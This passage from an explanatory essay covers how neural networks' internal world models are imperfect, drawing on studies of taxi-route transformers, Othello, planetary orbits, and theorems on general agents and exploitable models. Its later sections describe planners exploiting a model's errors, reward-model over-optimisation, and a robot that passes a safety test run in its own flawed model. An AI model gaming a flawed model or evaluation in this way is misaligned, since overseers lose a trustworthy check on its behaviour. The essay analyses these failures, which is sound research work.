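| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would contain at least one, which is close to the 31% of the network's routes that failed. A single detour was therefore probably enough to make a route fail in most cases.

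The variety of the routes seems to matter more than their number. The random-walk network was about 17 times as large as the shortest-route network and had almost 40 times as much data, which could explain its advantage. But a third network was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route network, and it did no better than the shortest-route network. It was trained on noisy shortest routes, which are the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths.

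The board game Othello gave a similar result. A network trained on championship games made only legal moves in every game when none of its moves were replaced, but in only 66% of games when 1% were replaced at random. With the same replacement rate, a network trained on computer-generated games made only legal moves in 99% of games.

Nobody has corrected the shortest-route network's map while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, so we don't know whether the map's errors helped on ordinary trips or had no effect. They cannot have done much harm on those trips, since nearly all the network's routes were the shortest possible.

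### A bad map or a lost driver?

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street wherever a route made an illegal turn. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to real routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much cleaner, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

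Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They averaged the random-walk network's activations over many visits to each intersection to get a typical pattern for each one. For 99.6% of intersections, matching new activations to the nearest typical pattern identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time.

They also tested whether the network used these patterns. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern and added the pattern of another intersection one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the turn that leads to the destination from the second intersection. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in only 8% of tests with random patterns.

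The random-walk network therefore has a good map but sometimes gets the taxi's position on it wrong. The patterns for different intersections overlap, and when the pattern for the true position is weak, another can become stronger. The true pattern weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These conditions hold for 0.1% of positions in the training data but 5.4% of those in the rides used to draw the map.

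Beckmann and colleagues then ran something close to a repair test by strengthening the pattern for the true position after every move. The errors in position were harmful, since this change raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and success on a test with hostile detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

The overlap between patterns limits the damage. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so a network that confuses two of them will often still make a legal turn, and it usually recovers its place soon afterwards. This confusion is harmless when the taxi only has to make legal turns, but it can be harmful when the taxi has to reach a particular address.

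The compression measure is also imperfect. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the network's activations identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, during difficult continuations.

This defence does not apply to the shortest-route network, where the same method could read only 12.7% of intersections correctly at least 90% of the time. That standard is stricter than the one used by Vafa and colleagues, whose probe found the right intersection in 91% of cases overall. The network did have a usable internal representation of direction, since changing it steered the taxi to within about 26 degrees of the chosen heading. That representation, together with some familiar stretches of street, may be enough for ordinary trips.

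Better training makes the networks less fragile. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With 75% detours, 85% of routes were valid, compared with 74% in the original experiment, although the test trips were different. The figure rose to 95% when the network also learned to predict either its own next internal state or several turns at once. Predicting several turns also made networks trained on shortest routes more robust to 1% detours, according to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

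### New goals

A model can also fail in a familiar situation if it has to do something new there. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

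$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

The network predicted the forces badly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities. Such a search can also produce strange formulas when predictions are merely noisy, so the five results are better evidence that the network hadn't learned a general law than that it had learned five false ones.

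Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits, gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable.

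What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. When a network was given the last 100, its activations contained the shape of the orbit almost perfectly but the force only approximately. When it was given only the last two, the reverse was true. The network given 100 positions predicted the orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two.

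The network with the longer view has learned to describe one planet's path around a sun as an ellipse, which is correct but less general than the law of gravity. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, the old ellipse would no longer apply, but the law would. Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent forces to do better in unfamiliar cases like this, but have not shown that they do.

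In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found an error that is more clearly a distortion. When they trained networks further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Such an error doesn't matter for choosing a legal move, but it does matter for a new question, such as which player has more pieces. Networks that distinguished boards better also did better on such questions.

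### Can a general agent have a false world model?

The more goals an agent has to achieve, the more of its errors matter, as in the simulations by Berke and colleagues. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents that can achieve many long-term goals.

Their agents receive goals with up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the switch, then reach the hall". An agent may also receive two alternative goals and succeed by achieving either. Let $\delta$ be its largest shortfall compared with the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. The theorem says that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for enough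 goals can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses choices between two goals that cannot both be achieved. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and the agent must choose whether to aim for the door opening more than $k$ times in the next 100 presses or at most $k$ times. A perfect agent switches from the first goal to the second when $k$ reaches about 30, so its switching point reveals the probability. An agent that acted as if the probability were 50% would still choose "more than 40 times", which happens only about 1% of the time. A better agent would choose "at most 40 times" and almost always succeed.

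The guarantee becomes stronger as the goals get longer. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error can be at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.007 for 10,001 steps.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the complete state. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out fatal crashes and other permanent damage. The agent must meet the standard of success on every goal of up to $n$ steps, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals.

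Real agents may not meet that standard. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The probabilities recovered from their choices still became more accurate on average as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem allows several kinds of distortion, including ignoring rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound at 101 steps is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent could therefore act as if the event never happened and still satisfy the bound, which is a serious gap if the event is an accident.

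Agents whose goals all concern the next step are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

The theorem also concerns what an agent's behaviour reveals, not whether any particular internal state is accurate. The car whose brakes are tuned to distance readings that are too short stops where a car with perfect readings would. Someone who inferred distances from its braking would get them right, even though the estimator is off by a fifth. A general agent could contain many such pairs of errors that cancel out.

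Most systems have much narrower goals than the theorem requires, so they can leave out a great deal. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that models trained only to predict rewards and values, such as MuZero's, may omit facts that matter for safety. Two situations can have the same expected reward but differ in which action is safe.

### Stronger optimisation

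A planner that compares more options is more likely to find one that its world model overrates. Suppose 99% of the plans a robot could try are ordinary ones. They are equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 5, and the model values them correctly. The remaining 1% exploit an error in the model, which values them at 10 although they really lose 10. The planner picks some plans at random and carries out the one with the highest predicted value:

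| Plans compared | Chance of including a bad plan | Average real result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 63% | −4.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | −10.0 |

Comparing ten plans gives better results than picking one at random, but comparing a hundred gives much worse results. The model is the same each time, so someone who tested it with a weak planner might conclude that its errors hardly matter. Over-optimised reward models fail in the same way. MuZero reduces the risk by searching mostly among familiar actions, because its model is less accurate for unfamiliar policies.

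The optimistic models of Eysenbach and colleagues may be vulnerable to this. In one, the puck slides towards the robot's arm by itself, so a planner that searched hard enough could find that the best plan under the model is to wait for the puck.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that mistakes of this kind are very hard to rule out. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some policy above one that is really better. A model is safe from this if it ranks all policies correctly, as some value-equivalent models do, or if it gives every policy the same value. The paper proves that these are the only safe models if the agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions freely, even within a small range, and the policies really do differ in value. Under these conditions, a model that fails to tell apart some policies of different value, but not all policies, must also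 put some pair in the wrong order.

The proof relies on small changes to a policy. If a change makes the policy better in reality but worse according to the model, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If no such change exists for any policy, the model is always right about which small changes are improvements, and the proof shows that it must then rank all policies correctly. The result holds even if the agent considers only policies close to the best.

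A wrong ranking may matter little if the two policies are almost equally good. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without risking a large mistake. Let $d$ be the largest amount by which the model can misjudge the probability of any outcome of a single action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Suppose a mistake counts as large only if the model prefers the wrong policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and that policy is really worse by more than $\varepsilon$. Such mistakes are impossible if the agent's effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

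$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/d}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, a model that is off by at most 1% is safe for 11 steps. To be safe for 101 steps, it can be off by at most 0.01%. Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

These worst-case results show that a badly misranked pair of policies could exist beyond the safe horizon, but not that a real planner would find it. The paper doesn't measure how often planners find such pairs. In the robot example, the outcome depended on how common the overrated plans were and how many plans the planner compared, which the theorem doesn't cover.

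### Fragile features

An attacker can also search for a model's weaknesses. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, changes too small for people to notice can make a network label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks are vulnerable because they rely on faint patterns that do predict the right label but that an attacker can easily change. If so, these mistakes don't prove that the network has learned something false.

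Let $y$ be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let $f(x)$ be a number calculated from an image $x$, such as a measure of its texture. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse this with a small change $\Delta$:

$$E[y f(x)] > 0, \qquad E\Big[\min_{\Delta}\, y f(x+\Delta)\Big] \le 0.$$

For example, the texture measure might average 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. If an invisible change can shift it by 0.2 in either direction, the attacker can make cats look like dogs by this measure, and vice versa.

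To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images so that a network assigned each one a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the images to match. Most of them now looked mislabelled to a person, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. It could only have learned this from the faint patterns, so those patterns must predict the real categories.

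These features are fragile, but they aren't false. The texture of a normal photograph is evidence about the animal in it, so a repair test has no incorrect value to replace. But the features have the same practical drawback as many useful distortions. A network trained to ignore them usually does a little worse on ordinary images and much better on images that someone has tampered with.

### A second user

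A distortion can become harmful even if the original system and its surroundings stay the same, because someone else may start using the distorted number. In the car with the tuned brakes, a reading of 32 metres makes the controller brake at a true distance of 40 metres, as it should. Suppose the manufacturer now shows the same reading on the dashboard, and the car needs 36 metres to stop. A driver who sees "32 m" will think it is too late to brake and may swerve into the next lane, although braking would have left 4 metres to spare.

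An accident investigator could make a similar mistake. The car's records would show that it started braking 32 metres from the obstacle, 8 metres later than its design requires. The investigator might blame the brake controller, even though it acted at the right moment.

The second user may also be a safety test. Wang and colleagues point out that developers use world models to evaluate policies as well as to train them, and that an evaluation is more useful if it is independent of the system being tested. If developers train and test a robot in the same model, and pucks in that model slide towards the robot's arm, a robot that just waits for the puck will pass.

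The manufacturer can protect the driver without affecting the brakes by multiplying the reading by 1.25 before displaying it. If it doesn't, drivers may learn to add a quarter to every reading themselves. Replacing the estimator with a perfect one would then mislead them in the other direction, because they would take a true 40 metres for 50. As more people and components adapt to an error, more of them have to change when someone corrects it.
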